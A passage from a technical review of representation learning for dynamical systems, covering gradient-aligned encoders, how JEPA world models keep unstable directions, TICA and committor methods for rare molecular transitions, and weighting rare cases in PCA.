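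### Nonlinear encoders

A linear encoder can't follow a system whose states lie near a curved surface. Autoencoders can, but training them to reconstruct the state brings back the original problem. Otto, Macchio and Rowley therefore changed both the training objective and the network. Their gradient-aligned objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle g,\; x - P(x)\rangle^2\big],$$

where $P(x)$ is the decoded copy of $x$ and $g$ is a sampled gradient. It penalizes a reconstruction error only to the extent that the error would change future outputs. For a stable linear system observed for long enough, minimizing it with a linear encoder is equivalent to balanced truncation.

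The network's layers are built so that decoding a latent and then encoding the result returns the original latent. This lets training shape the fibres, the sets of physical states that the encoder maps to the same latent. PCA's fibres are perpendicular to the directions it keeps, but in a system with fast and slow parts, the fibres should follow the fast motion, so that states with the same latent soon evolve in the same way.

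The researchers show how much this matters with a system of one slow and one fast variable, which has two stable resting points and an unstable one between them. They approximated, to within 0.05, the curve on which the system settles. Projecting the motion onto this approximate curve at right angles made the stable points unstable and the unstable one stable. This happened because the projection added part of the fast variable's strong pull towards the true curve to the slow variable's motion, and that part outweighed the slow variable's own motion. Projecting along the fast direction gave the right behaviour on the same approximate curve. A model can therefore reconstruct states accurately and still get the direction of the motion wrong.

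They then compared training objectives on a three-variable model of the swirling wake behind a cylinder, compressed to two latent numbers. With a standard autoencoder and the smaller of two training sets, the gradient-aligned objective had a forecast error of 0.014, compared with 0.076 for the reconstruction objective, but its reconstruction error on the settled states was about twice as high. Another objective, which compares the compressed model's velocity with the original system's, gave the lowest forecast error, but only with the specially built network. Compressing three numbers to two is a very small test, and these results don't show whether the approach scales to images.

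Other recent methods make balanced truncation itself nonlinear. *Nonlinear balanced truncation model reduction through scalable Taylor series* (2026) computes a curved change of coordinates, then drops the coordinates that are hardest to excite and observe. *Gramians for a New Class of Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) applies balanced truncation to a linear stand-in for the nonlinear system, so the classical error guarantees can be used. In tests by Zolman and colleagues, the kernel version of CoBRAS predicted turbulent bursts modestly better than the linear version, but its coordinates were harder to interpret.

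### When sensitivity is unavailable or misleading

CoBRAS needs gradients, which most simulators don't provide and a physical machine can't. Zolman and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the turbulent flow one time unit ahead and used the network's gradients. The first two coordinates were nearly identical to those from the real simulator. However, a network trained to minimize average error may be inaccurate in rare states, and its gradients there would then be unreliable too.

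Some methods avoid simulator gradients. In *Data-driven model reduction via non-intrusive optimization of projection operators and reduced-order dynamics*, Padovan, Vollmer and Bodony (2024) fit the projection and the compressed model together to recorded trajectories. They compared the result with TrOOP on two of their three test systems, and it was almost as accurate. In *Linearly-Recurrent Autoencoder Networks for Learning Dynamics*, Otto and Rowley (2017) trained an autoencoder to predict the state several steps ahead, so that losing a small feature increases the prediction error once the feature's effects have grown.

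The output also has to change smoothly with the state. The earlier two-sensor machine fails when the second reading exceeds 3. If its output is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, the output is flat on both sides of that threshold, so practically every sampled gradient is zero and neither sensor appears to matter. Using the distance from the threshold as the output would fix this.

Looking further ahead can also hide a precursor. In the turbulent flow, one pattern known to help trigger bursts was the top CoBRAS coordinate when the outputs covered one time unit, but it no longer appeared clearly among the first six coordinates when they covered eight. Zolman and colleagues explain that over long periods in a chaotic system, the gradients mostly reflect the system's ordinary behaviour. The change did little harm here, since burst predictions from four coordinates were almost the same at every setting.

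For rare hazards, the most serious limitation is that $W_g$ averages over the sampled states. Suppose the earlier coordinate, with variance 1 and a squared sensitivity of 400, affects the outputs in only one state in a thousand. Its average squared sensitivity falls to 0.4, so discarding it adds only 0.4 to the bound. Discarding the high-variance coordinate would add 1, so CoBRAS drops the rarely active coordinate instead.

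Small samples make this worse. A set of 120 independent gradient samples has an 89% chance of including none from the rare state, in which case the estimated sensitivity is zero. If the rare state made up 1% of the samples and nothing else changed, the coordinate would add 4 to the bound and CoBRAS would keep it. But collecting those samples requires already knowing which states are dangerous, or at least where to look for them.

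## How can a world model be made to keep unstable directions?

A pole standing on a cart falls over unless something keeps correcting it, because even a tiny tilt grows. A good controller holds the tilt to a fraction of a degree, so the tilt adds almost nothing to the variance of the data. CoBRAS can find an unstable direction like this tilt because future outputs depend strongly on it, but the method needs gradients from a simulator. Several papers from 2026 look for training objectives that keep such directions using only recorded observations and actions.

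### Unstable directions and detectability

Near the upright position, small errors follow a linear rule,

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Ba_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state and $a_t$ is the action. If $Av = \lambda v$, each step multiplies an error along the direction $v$ by $\lambda$. The direction is unstable if $|\lambda| > 1$ and stable if $|\lambda| < 1$. At $|\lambda| = 1$ the error persists.

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a cart and pole, for which $\lambda$ is about 1.097 per step of 0.02 seconds. At that rate, a tilt of 0.1 degrees grows to about 10 degrees in one second. The unstable direction combines the tilt with the speed of falling. A pole that leans by the same amount but swings back at the right speed comes to rest upright, so that combination is stable. A single image can't distinguish the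 two combinations because it doesn't show speed.

Suppose the latent is a linear function of the state, $z_t = Fx_t$. Toso and colleagues prove that a controller that receives only the latents can stabilise a linear system if and only if the system is detectable through them. This means that any part of the state that the latents never reveal decays to zero on its own. They assume that actions can influence every direction that doesn't decay, and that the original observations reveal the full state.

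To see why detectability is necessary, take a direction $v$ with $Av = \lambda v$, $|\lambda| \geq 1$ and $Fv = 0$, and start two copies of the system in states that differ by $v$. Their latents are equal, so the controller applies the same action to both. After $t$ steps the states differ by $\lambda^t v$, which never shrinks and still doesn't appear in the latent, so the controller can't bring both copies to rest. Conversely, if the system is detectable, the controller can run a model alongside it and use each new latent to correct the model's estimate of the state.

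The two-coordinate system that Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian constructed, in which the hidden coordinate grows exponentially, is not detectable.

### Why accurate prediction is not enough

A JEPA can minimise its prediction loss and its SIGReg penalty while discarding every unstable direction. Toso and colleagues prove this with a short construction. Choose coordinates so that the directions that don't decay come first:

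$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{u,t+1} \\ x_{s,t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_u & \Delta \\ 0 & A_s \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_{u,t} \\ x_{s,t} \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} B_u \\ B_s \end{pmatrix} a_t.$$

The zero means that $x_u$ never affects $x_s$, and every linear system has coordinates of this form. Now let the encoder read only the stable part, $z_t = F_s x_{s,t}$, with $F_s$ invertible. Then

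$$z_{t+1} = F_sA_sF_s^{-1}z_t + F_sB_sa_t.$$

The next latent depends only on the current latent and the action, so a predictor can forecast it with zero error. If $x_s$ is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_s$, setting $F_s = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ makes the latent standard normal, which also minimizes SIGReg.

The paper's smallest example has one unstable coordinate $u$ and one stable coordinate $s$:

$$u_{t+1} = 1.25u_t + a_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = 0.85s_t + 0.6a_t.$$

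If the latent holds only $s$ and the controller sets $a_t = ks_t$, the combined system has the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1.25 & k \\ 0 & 0.85 + 0.6k \end{bmatrix}.$$

One of its eigenvalues is 1.25 whatever the value of $k$, so an error in $u$ grows about 87-fold in 20 steps.

An encoder that holds only $u$ also has zero prediction error, because $u$ is just as predictable as $s$ once the action is known. The prediction loss is therefore the same whether the encoder drops the stable or the unstable coordinate, which is an exact version of the tie suggested earlier for the red ball. Lutkus and colleagues prove that predicting further ahead doesn't break the tie. Even a latent with room for all the unstable directions can miss one if it has fewer dimensions than the state.

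These theorems show only that the loss can happen. Lutkus and colleagues trained linear models with a four-number latent on a simulated flexible arm, a chain of 20 hinged sections with 40 state variables and one unstable direction. With most regularisers, latent prediction led to a stabilising controller in at most one of eight runs. But when they applied SIGReg to all the states along each trajectory, as LeWorldModel does, and chose its weight favourably, all eight runs succeeded at prediction horizons from 2 to 20 steps. That version was less reliable with finite data. Given 1,000 recorded trajectories, it succeeded on four of five datasets with one controller design method and on two of five with another.

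### Reconstructing the actions

Inverse dynamics gives the encoder a reason to keep what the actions change. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train a network to recover each action from the latents just before and after it. Toso and colleagues extend this to a sequence. In their endpoint inverse dynamics, a network $D$ receives only the first and last latents of a window and has to reconstruct all $H$ actions in between. The loss is

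$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\big\|D(z_t, z_{t+H})_k - a_{t+k}\big\|^2\right].$$

Applying the linear rule $H$ times gives

$$x_{t+H} = A^Hx_t + C_H\mathbf{a}, \qquad C_H = \begin{bmatrix} A^{H-1}B & \cdots & AB & B \end{bmatrix},$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ stacks the $H$ actions. Fix the starting state. The last latent then varies only through $FC_H\mathbf{a}$, so if $D$ recovers every action sequence exactly, different sequences must give different values of $FC_H\mathbf{a}$.

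A direction $v$ is reachable if some action sequence $q$ moves the state along it, so that $v = C_Hq$. If the encoder discarded $v$, then $FC_Hq = Fv = 0$, the same result as taking no action. With exact reconstruction, this is possible only if $q = 0$, which makes $v = 0$. Exact reconstruction therefore preserves every direction that the actions can reach within $H$ steps.

The proof requires varied actions from almost every starting state, so recordings of a controller that always responds the same way would not qualify. It also requires the latent and the state to have at least $mH$ dimensions each, where $m$ is the number of dimensions in each action.

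This last condition is more restrictive than it looks when there is a single actuator. In the two-coordinate example, one action always moves $u$ and $s$ together. Moving $u$ alone takes two actions, the second of which cancels the effect on $s$. But a latent with one number can't encode two independent actions. With $H = 1$, a latent that holds only $s$ reconstructs the action perfectly, since

$$a_t = \frac{s_{t+1} - 0.85s_t}{0.6},$$

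and the unstable coordinate is still missing. The linearised cart and pole has the same problem. It has four state variables, so moving the state exactly along the unstable direction takes four actions, while the latent in the experiment had three numbers. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee success in either of the paper's own linear demonstrations.

A second theorem suggests why the method can work anyway. As the horizon grows, the directions in which actions move the state most strongly converge to the unstable ones. In the two-coordinate example, the squared response of $u$ to past actions, summed over the horizon, is 2.8 times that of $s$ for one step and about 120 times for ten. A strong response should be easier for an imperfectly trained network to recover, which gives a reason to expect the method to work but doesn't guarantee it.

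### What the experiments found

In the two-coordinate demonstration, the starting values of the unstable coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.3 for the stable one, so their variance was 900 times smaller. Toso and colleagues chose this imbalance because a policy that avoids failure rarely records large deviations in an unstable direction. With prediction and SIGReg, the learned direction was badly misaligned with the true one, and the resulting controller failed. Using endpoint inverse dynamics instead produced a controller that stabilised the system from all four starting points shown. The two methods differed in the same way on the linearised cart and pole.

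They then trained nonlinear models with 192-number latents on three simulated tasks. CartPole is the balancing task, in Walker2D a two-legged robot has to walk, and in PointMaze a ball has to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze. PointMaze has no unstable directions. The regulator in the table is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which computes its feedback from a linear approximation of the model around the target state. The search planner tries many action sequences in the full model and refines the best ones.

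| Task and controller | True dynamics | Prediction with SIGReg | Prediction with endpoint inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, regulator | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CartPole, search planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Walker2D, distance walked | 14.43 m | 0.66 m | 9.15 m |
| PointMaze, regulator | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| PointMaze, search planner | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The first row is the paper's main result, but the second row suggests that the SIGReg model had not erased the unstable direction, since the search planner could hardly have balanced the pole in all ten trials without it. The model probably kept the information, but its linear approximation near the upright position was poor. Toso and colleagues accept that these models retain enough information for the planner. So CartPole is good evidence that action reconstruction makes a latent easier to use for control, but weak evidence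 that ordinary JEPA training discards unstable directions in practice.

The benefit under planning is much larger on Walker2D. But the robot's torso height averaged 0.92 m at the end of the trials, compared with 1.21 m under the true dynamics, so its gait was probably deteriorating. The planner also started its search from actions proposed by a policy that could already walk. On PointMaze the differences are only one or two trials out of ten, which suggests that the method does no harm where nothing is unstable. All the models came from a single training seed.

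The encoders received direct measurements of the robot's state along with the images, including the pole's angle and speed in CartPole. When the researchers removed these measurements from three models built on iBOT, a frozen image encoder, success fell to zero with every controller. The images and short history apparently didn't reveal speed reliably, so the results don't show that the method works from vision alone.

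Results with frozen encoders also varied. Adding endpoint inverse dynamics gave the regulator a 100% success rate with iBOT but 0% with DINOv2. Small changes in the cart and pole moved DINOv2's latent 22 to 26 times as far as the physical state, while iBOT's latent moved about as far as the physical state. DINOv2's sensitivity makes it hard to learn a model in which the upright pole stays still.

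### Reconstructing future states

In concurrent work, Lutkus and colleagues object that detectability guarantees only that some stabilising controller exists, and an engineer who has only the learned model may not be able to find it. Finding it also requires that states with the same latent still share a latent after the same action. If the system is detectable and this condition holds exactly, feedback that stabilises the latent model stabilises the real system, and vice versa. The objection applies more to the proof than to the method, because Toso and colleagues also train with a prediction loss, which pushes the encoder towards this condition.

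Their alternative is a multi-step backward loss. The model encodes the first state, predicts the latent $t$ steps ahead, and decodes that prediction into a physical state:

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big\|x_t - D\big(f_z^t(E(x_0), a_0, \dots, a_{t-1})\big)\big\|^2.$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $D$ is now a decoder, and $f_z^t$ applies the latent model $t$ times. If the latent lacks a stable direction, the error dies away, so its average over a long window shrinks towards zero, but the error keeps growing if the missing direction is unstable.

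The window has to be long enough for this growth to outweigh a small starting variance. In the two-coordinate example, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.3, no actions, and a representation that can hold only one number, dropping the unstable coordinate gives a lower loss than dropping the stable one for windows of up to 15 steps, and a higher loss from 16 steps on. With $T = 0$, the loss is ordinary reconstruction loss, and minimizing it would keep the stable coordinate.

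For linear systems, Lutkus and colleagues prove that minimising this loss, together with a prediction loss and a regulariser, produces a model that can be used to compute a stabilising controller. The latent only needs enough dimensions for the directions that don't decay, apart from a technical condition on its exact size, and the loss doesn't have to reach zero. The proof also makes stronger assumptions, namely that the encoder receives the full state, every direction starts with the same variance, the window and loss weights are large enough, and training finds a global minimum. The controller must also minimise a particular measure of sensitivity to disturbances.

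On the linearised flexible arm, no run succeeded with windows of up to 10 steps, but 39 of 40 succeeded with windows of 20 steps. In a nonlinear simulation with windows of 40 steps, the controller brought the arm upright even when its tip started 70 cm to the side. With the model trained only on latent prediction, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

The global minimum can be hard to find, however. With three unstable directions and a latent of three numbers, none of 80 runs from the standard starting point captured all three directions, whatever the window length. All 80 did when the researchers held the latent model's growth rate, for the first 500 training steps, at the rate measured in the data.

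The backward loss is also less attractive for images because the decoder would have to reproduce pixels, which would again give large visual features more weight than small ones. Lutkus and colleagues themselves consider action reconstruction more practical for images.

### Hazards that the agent cannot move

Training an encoder to reconstruct actions does little to make it keep anything that actions don't affect. Ivashkov and colleagues trained a model on images of two dots, one that the agent moved and one that moved at random. Almost all the variation in the 64-number latent lay along two directions, which matched the controlled dot's two coordinates. The encoder left out the other dot. Encoding it would have made the next latent harder to predict without helping to recover the action. In another test, the agent could move a triangle but not rotate it. A decoder trained afterward on the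 latents drew the triangle as a blur averaged over all orientations.

This model can also lose information about objects that the agent moves only by pushing them. In a task where the agent pushes a block into position, a nonlinear probe recovered 88% of the variance in the block's orientation from the model's latent, compared with 99% from a model trained with SIGReg. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information irrelevant to the training actions and regard this as a feature, but it is a serious gap for a robot that has to avoid other things in its surroundings.

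A fixed obstacle is the clearest case. If a robot moves ten centimetres forward, the action is the same whether or not a crate stands a metre ahead, so the actions to be reconstructed carry no information about the crate. The crate might help explain an action once the robot hits it and pushing forward no longer produces movement, but that is too late to avoid the collision.

Training on recorded behaviour can indirectly lead a model to keep the crate in its latents. If the data come from a driver who steers around obstacles, and the first and last latents don't fully determine the route, knowing where the crate stood helps predict the driver's actions. Data from random actions don't have this effect, because those actions aren't chosen to avoid the crate.

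The stability theorems don't fill this gap. The crate's position is a direction with $\lambda = 1$ that no action can influence, and both papers assume that there are no such directions. The backward loss penalises leaving the crate out, but the error neither grows nor decays, so a longer window doesn't increase its average. Omitting a crate that appears in one clip in a thousand therefore still adds little to the total loss. Theory for multi-step inverse models has a similar scope. *Hamiltonian JEPA* (2026) summarises it as showing that these models identify the part of the state that the agent controls, and only under certain assumptions.

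One design, *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026), splits the latent into 128 numbers for what the actions influence and 64 for everything else, and the planner uses only the 128. This helped when coloured rectangles moved along the edges of the image. In a task where a thin two-jointed arm reaches for a target, planning succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 10% for the model from Ivashkov and colleagues and 7% for LeWorldModel.

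The rectangles never touched the arm, and the method assumes that the two parts of the world never interact. Byrd and colleagues point out that this assumption excludes a person working next to the robot. A safety filter could in principle read the 64 numbers that the planner ignores, but training rewards predictability and spread in those numbers, so they could also fail to represent a person who steps in suddenly.

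## How are coordinates for rare molecular transitions learned?

A protein in water vibrates constantly but rarely changes shape. A typical atom-by-atom simulation advances in steps of about 2 femtoseconds, while the small protein Trp-cage takes about 14 microseconds to fold, or 7 billion steps. Nearly every recorded frame therefore shows vibration within one shape. To study the change, chemists look for a coordinate, a number computed from the atoms' positions that tracks progress from one shape to another. One or a few such coordinates serve as a low-dimensional latent. PCA can easily miss them because it finds the largest motions, which are often fast, while the change of shape can be slow and small.

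### Ranking directions by slowness

Time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA) ranks directions by autocorrelation, the correlation between a coordinate's value now and its value after a fixed delay $\tau$, the lag time. Let $C(0)$ be the covariance matrix of the measurements, and let $C(\tau)$ hold the covariances between measurements now and measurements $\tau$ later. TICA looks for the direction $u$ that maximizes

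$$A(u) = \frac{u^\top C(\tau)\,u}{u^\top C(0)\,u}.$$

The denominator is the variance along $u$, so the size of a motion cancels out. The solutions satisfy $C(\tau)u = \lambda C(0)u$, where $\lambda$ is the autocorrelation. Each solution has a timescale of $-\tau/\ln\lambda$.

Suppose a molecule has two independent coordinates, and the lag time is 1 nanosecond.

| Coordinate | Variance | Autocorrelation | Timescale |
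|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 100 | 0.2 | 0.6 ns |
| Change of shape | 1 | 0.98 | 49 ns |

With only one coordinate, PCA keeps the vibration, which accounts for 99% of the variance, and TICA keeps the change of shape.

TICA also treats rarity differently, penalizing short visits to a state much more than rare ones, provided the data contain enough visits to estimate the autocorrelation. Suppose a molecule spends one ten-thousandth of its time in some shape and has a 1% chance of leaving it in each nanosecond. A variable that is 1 in that shape and 0 elsewhere has an autocorrelation of about 0.99 over one nanosecond. If the shape becomes ten times rarer but each visit lasts as long, the variable's variance falls tenfold but its autocorrelation hardly changes.

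Perez-Hernandez, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction*, tested this on two real molecules. One was KID, a floppy 30-residue piece of a protein, which they simulated thousands of times for 24 nanoseconds each. They built Markov models, which divide the configurations into small cells and estimate the chance of moving between them. The slowest process had a timescale of under 50 nanoseconds in a model based on ten principal components and about 220 nanoseconds in one based on ten TICA components. Apart from statistical error, the longer timescale is closer to the truth, because no function of the state of a system in equilibrium can have a higher autocorrelation than the true slowest process.

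The other molecule was a short peptide with a dye attached. Its largest motion separated the dye from one of the peptide's rings, but the separated structures were rare and reverted quickly. The slowest process involved smaller movements, as the ring moved from one side of the dye to the other. A single TICA component captured this process, which four principal components had missed. Distances within the peptide are similar whichever side the ring is on, so a model built from distances alone also missed it.

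### Neural networks and the return of variance

TICA can only combine its measurements linearly. Mardt, Pasquali and colleagues (2017), in *VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics*, replaced the linear combination with a neural network. For each configuration, the network outputs the probability of belonging to each of a few long-lived states. According to *GraphVAMPNet, using graph neural networks and variational approach to markov processes* (2022), training maximizes a quantity called the VAMP-2 score, which can be written as

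$$\big\|C_{00}^{-1/2}\,C_{0\tau}\,C_{\tau\tau}^{-1/2}\big\|_F^2.$$

Here $C_{00}$ and $C_{\tau\tau}$ are the covariances of the network's outputs now and one lag time later, and $C_{0\tau}$ is the covariance between the present and later outputs. The score is the sum of squared correlations between present and future outputs. It whitens the outputs, so the size of the underlying motion doesn't affect it.

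A time-lagged autoencoder looks similar but has a decoder. It encodes the configuration at time $t$ and decodes the latent into a prediction of the whole configuration at $t+\tau$. Chen, Sidky and Ferguson (2019), in *Capabilities and Limitations of Time-lagged Autoencoders for Slow Mode Discovery*, show that the decoder brings variance back into the objective. Take two independent coordinates with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and autocorrelations $A_1$ and $A_2$, and a linear latent that keeps only the first. The best prediction of that coordinate's later value is $A_1$ times its present value, which leaves an error of $\sigma_1^2(1-A_1^2)$. Losing the other coordinate adds its whole variance, $\sigma_2^2$, so the total is

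$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2A_1^2.$$

The autoencoder therefore keeps whichever coordinate has the larger $\sigma^2A^2$. In the example, that is 100 × 0.2² = 4 for the vibration and 0.96 for the change of shape, so it wrongly keeps the vibration, as PCA does. It is less biased than PCA, though, and would keep the change of shape if the vibration had less than 24 times its variance. After whitening, the scores are 0.04 for the vibration and 0.96 for the change of shape, so the linear autoencoder keeps the slow coordinate.

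Whitening the input doesn't ensure that a nonlinear autoencoder learns the slowest process. Chen and colleagues simulated a particle moving in two circular valleys, one inside the other, separated by a barrier. Crossing the barrier was the slowest process, with a timescale of about 105,000 steps, compared with 4,700 for moving around a valley. Even with whitened input, the autoencoder mostly learned the particle's angle instead of its distance from the centre, which identifies the valley. If the latent holds only the distance, the particle could be anywhere around the circle, so the decoder minimizes its error by outputting the centre. The loss is then 2, the same as with no latent, compared with about 1.44 when the latent holds the angle. Rescaling the two inputs can't help here. In general, equalizing the variance that nonlinear coordinates explain would require already knowing the slow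 one.

They then produced the same failure with simulations of alanine dipeptide, a standard 22-atom test molecule. Its slowest motion is a rotation about one bond. Their input encoded that rotation as a small change in the radius of a ring and a faster rotation as the position around the ring. The autoencoder learned the faster rotation, and when they swapped the encodings, it learned the slow one. A variant of VAMPnets found the slow rotation with both inputs. They designed these inputs to mislead the autoencoder, so the result doesn't show how often the failure happens with ordinary inputs.

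TICA and VAMPnets favor slow features. The same bias led JEPAs to omit the ball from their representations of Pong, but it suits molecules better because the changes chemists want to study are often the slowest.

### The committor

Slowness is still an indirect criterion. For a transition from shape A to shape B, the committor measures progress directly:

$$q(x) = P(\text{reach B before A} \mid \text{start from } x).$$

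The committor is the probability that a molecule will reach shape B before shape A. It is 0 in A, 1 in B and 0.5 at the transition state, where the molecule is equally likely to go either way. Configurations that look very different can have the same committor, and nearly identical ones can have very different committors. Once the committor is known, no other detail of the configuration helps predict which shape the molecule will reach first. If A were normal operation and B a failure, the committor would be the probability of failing before recovering, however little the relevant feature varied. *Path Sampling for Rare Events Boosted by Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the committor doesn't explain which structural features drive the transition.

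The obvious way to estimate $q(x)$ is to start $n$ simulations from $x$ and take the fraction that reach B first. Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026) note in *Approximating committor functions* that the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{nq}$ when $q$ is small. Estimating a committor of one in a million to within 10% would take 100 million simulations.

The state predictive information bottleneck (SPIB) needs only one long trajectory. Wang and Tiwary (2020), in *State Predictive Information Bottleneck*, train an encoder whose latent $z_t$ has to predict which state $y$ the molecule will be in after a delay $\Delta t$. The objective is to maximize

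$$I(z_t;\,y_{t+\Delta t}) - \beta\, I(x_t;\,z_t),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of each bit about the present configuration $x_t$. Vibration within a state doesn't help with this prediction, so the encoder has no reason to keep it. The states can start as arbitrary regions. During training, the method repeatedly relabels each configuration with the state that it will most probably be in after the delay, until the labels stop changing.

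On alanine dipeptide with a delay of 0.5 picoseconds, SPIB found three states, which held 61%, 37% and 2% of the data. With a delay of 2 picoseconds, it merged the two common states, which exchange on a timescale of about 4 picoseconds, but kept the rare one, which exchanges with the others over about 79 picoseconds. So SPIB can keep a rare state while merging common ones, but it would also drop a dangerous state that typically lasts less time than the delay.

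If movement within states is much faster than movement between them, the predicted probabilities can approximate the committor. Wang and Tiwary checked this by starting 50 short simulations from each of many configurations near the learned boundary. The fraction that reached the rare state first clustered around 0.5, as expected. But their training trajectory was about 10,000 times as long as the slowest timescale, so it contained many transitions.

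### Learning the committor from a variational principle

Many recent methods train a neural network on a property of the committor itself. Under a standard simplified model of molecular motion, called overdamped Langevin dynamics, the committor minimizes

$$\big\langle |\nabla q(x)|^2 \big\rangle$$

among all functions that equal 0 in A and 1 in B. The average weights each configuration by how often the molecule visits it. The function has to rise from 0 to 1 somewhere, and rising costs least where the molecule rarely goes. In one dimension, the slope at each point is inversely proportional to the time spent there. Reconstruction can ignore rare states at little cost, but this objective puts most of the committor's variation in them.

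*From Atoms to Dynamics* (Contreras Arredondo, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related principle to train a graph neural network to predict the committor directly from atomic coordinates, without hand-picked distances or angles as input. The learned committor can also be used to estimate the transition rate.

| Process | Estimated rate (per picosecond) | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
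| Trialanine | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Diels–Alder reaction | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Trp-cage folding | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 to 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

These estimates have the right order of magnitude across processes whose rates differ by a factor of about 10,000. But they can be off by up to a factor of four, so "precise", the paper's word for them, is too strong.

### Finding transitions without a good coordinate

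Ordinary simulations rarely sample the barrier between two shapes. Without data from the barrier, the variational objective doesn't determine the committor there, because it doesn't penalize a rise that falls between samples. Simulations can be pushed over the barrier, but pushing them efficiently requires a good coordinate, which the training was supposed to provide. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend to some extent on the coordinates they chose for pushing. The exception was Trp-cage, for which they had a 208-microsecond unbiased trajectory from a special-purpose supercomputer.

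Iterative methods start with a poor coordinate and improve it. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) credits Rotskoff and colleagues with introducing, in 2022, the idea of using a learned committor to direct further sampling. Trizio, Rossi and Parrinello (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas un committor, yet it samples like one*, describe a recent version:

1. Train a rough committor on short simulations of A and B alone.
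2. Run new simulations with an added energy term that attracts the molecule to places where the learned committor changes steeply. Another term discourages it from staying where it has already been.
3. Weight the new configurations to undo the effect of both terms, add them to the training data and train again.

One method needs less computation because its training objective uses the committor's slope with respect to chosen descriptors, such as distances, instead of all atomic positions. For a small molecule binding inside a larger one in water, this reduced the computation needed for training 100-fold. The method also produced many transitions between liquid and crystalline silicon, starting from data on the two pure phases. However, this objective doesn't target the exact committor, and for alanine dipeptide the sampling was centred slightly away from the true transition state.

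Pigeon and colleagues alternate training with adaptive multilevel splitting, which doesn't alter the forces. It starts a set of simulations from A, ranks them by how far they get along the current coordinate before returning to A, and replaces the worst with new branches of the better ones. If each round keeps half the simulations, 20 rounds are enough to reach an event with a probability of about one in a million. Ranking by the committor gives the smallest statistical error.

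They tested the loop on a particle in two dimensions whose route from A to B is shaped like a Z. The loop settled after four iterations. They then used splitting to estimate the probability of reaching B after leaving A. The learned committor gave 4.4 × 10⁻⁷, close to the 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ obtained with an accurate numerical committor. Ranking simulations by their progress along a straight line from A to B gave 0.34 × 10⁻⁷, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded the accurate value. The particle has to move backwards along that line on the middle stroke of the Z, so this ranking tends to discard simulations that are on the right route.

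### When iteration misses a pathway

The loop can also converge before it has found every route. Suppose a molecule can get from A to B by two routes and the early simulations find only one. The training data then contain nothing from the other route, so the learned committor there is an extrapolation. Pigeon and colleagues stop when successive committors agree on configurations from transitions they have already sampled. An undiscovered route contributes no such configurations, so the committors could agree almost perfectly even if the route is missing. If that route carried 90% of the transitions, the estimated rate would be a tenth of the true rate.

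A method that misses a route can still get the free-energy difference between the two shapes right, because that difference doesn't depend on the route. Trizio and colleagues validate their method largely with free energies, so their results are good evidence that it crosses barriers but weaker evidence that it finds every route. Comparing the forward and backward rates wouldn't reveal a missing route either. In equilibrium, each route carries as many transitions forward as backward, so missing one reduces both rates by the same factor.

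*Following the Committor Flow* (2025) handles several routes explicitly by running separate biased simulations along each one and merging routes that the molecule often switches between. Merging prevents the method from counting one route twice, but the initial set may still miss some routes. Starting from several different paths makes this less likely.

These committor methods also need someone to define B in advance. SPIB can discover states by itself, but only those the trajectory has visited. If nobody has seen or described a failure, there is no end state to aim for.

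## Does giving rare or costly cases more weight keep their features?

Training can drop a rare feature with little increase in loss because the loss is averaged over all the data. One remedy is to give some cases more weight in that average. The weight can depend on an example's label, on the size of an error or outcome, or on how much a feature helps predict reward. Extra weight can preserve a feature only if the data include the hazard it represents and something marks that hazard as important.

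Showing rare examples more often can change which features are worth keeping only if training does not reduce their loss to compensate. *Variational Disentanglement for Rare Event Modeling* (Xiu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes importance sampling, which draws some examples more often and reduces their loss by the same factor. If training draws a one-in-10,000 state 100 times as often, about 92% of batches of 256 contain it, compared with 2.5% before. The encoder gets a more regular signal about the state, but with the reduced loss, merging it with the normal state still adds only $p(1-p)d^2$ to the average loss.

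### Weighting labelled examples

Tembine proposes tail-preserving PCA, which gives an example $x_i$ the weight $w_i = 1+\alpha$ if it belongs to a rare, high-impact class and $w_i = 1$ otherwise. The method computes

$$\mu_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \Sigma_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i (x_i-\mu_w)(x_i-\mu_w)^\top}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and keeps the leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma_w$ instead of those of the ordinary covariance matrix.

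This doesn't help the machine that fails when the second of its two sensor readings exceeds 3. The two readings are independent, so the first has a variance of 1,000,000 among failures too. The second reading's weighted variance never exceeds about 3.3 for any $\alpha$. It peaks when failures carry about 46% of the total weight, then falls as the weighted mean moves towards the failures. So with one component, the method always keeps the first reading.

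Rescaling both readings to variance 1 beforehand fixes this. With $\alpha = 100$, failures carry 12% of the weight, which raises the second reading's variance to about 2 while the first stays at 1, so tail-preserving PCA keeps the second reading. The failure labels are needed because rescaling alone gives PCA no basis for ranking the directions.

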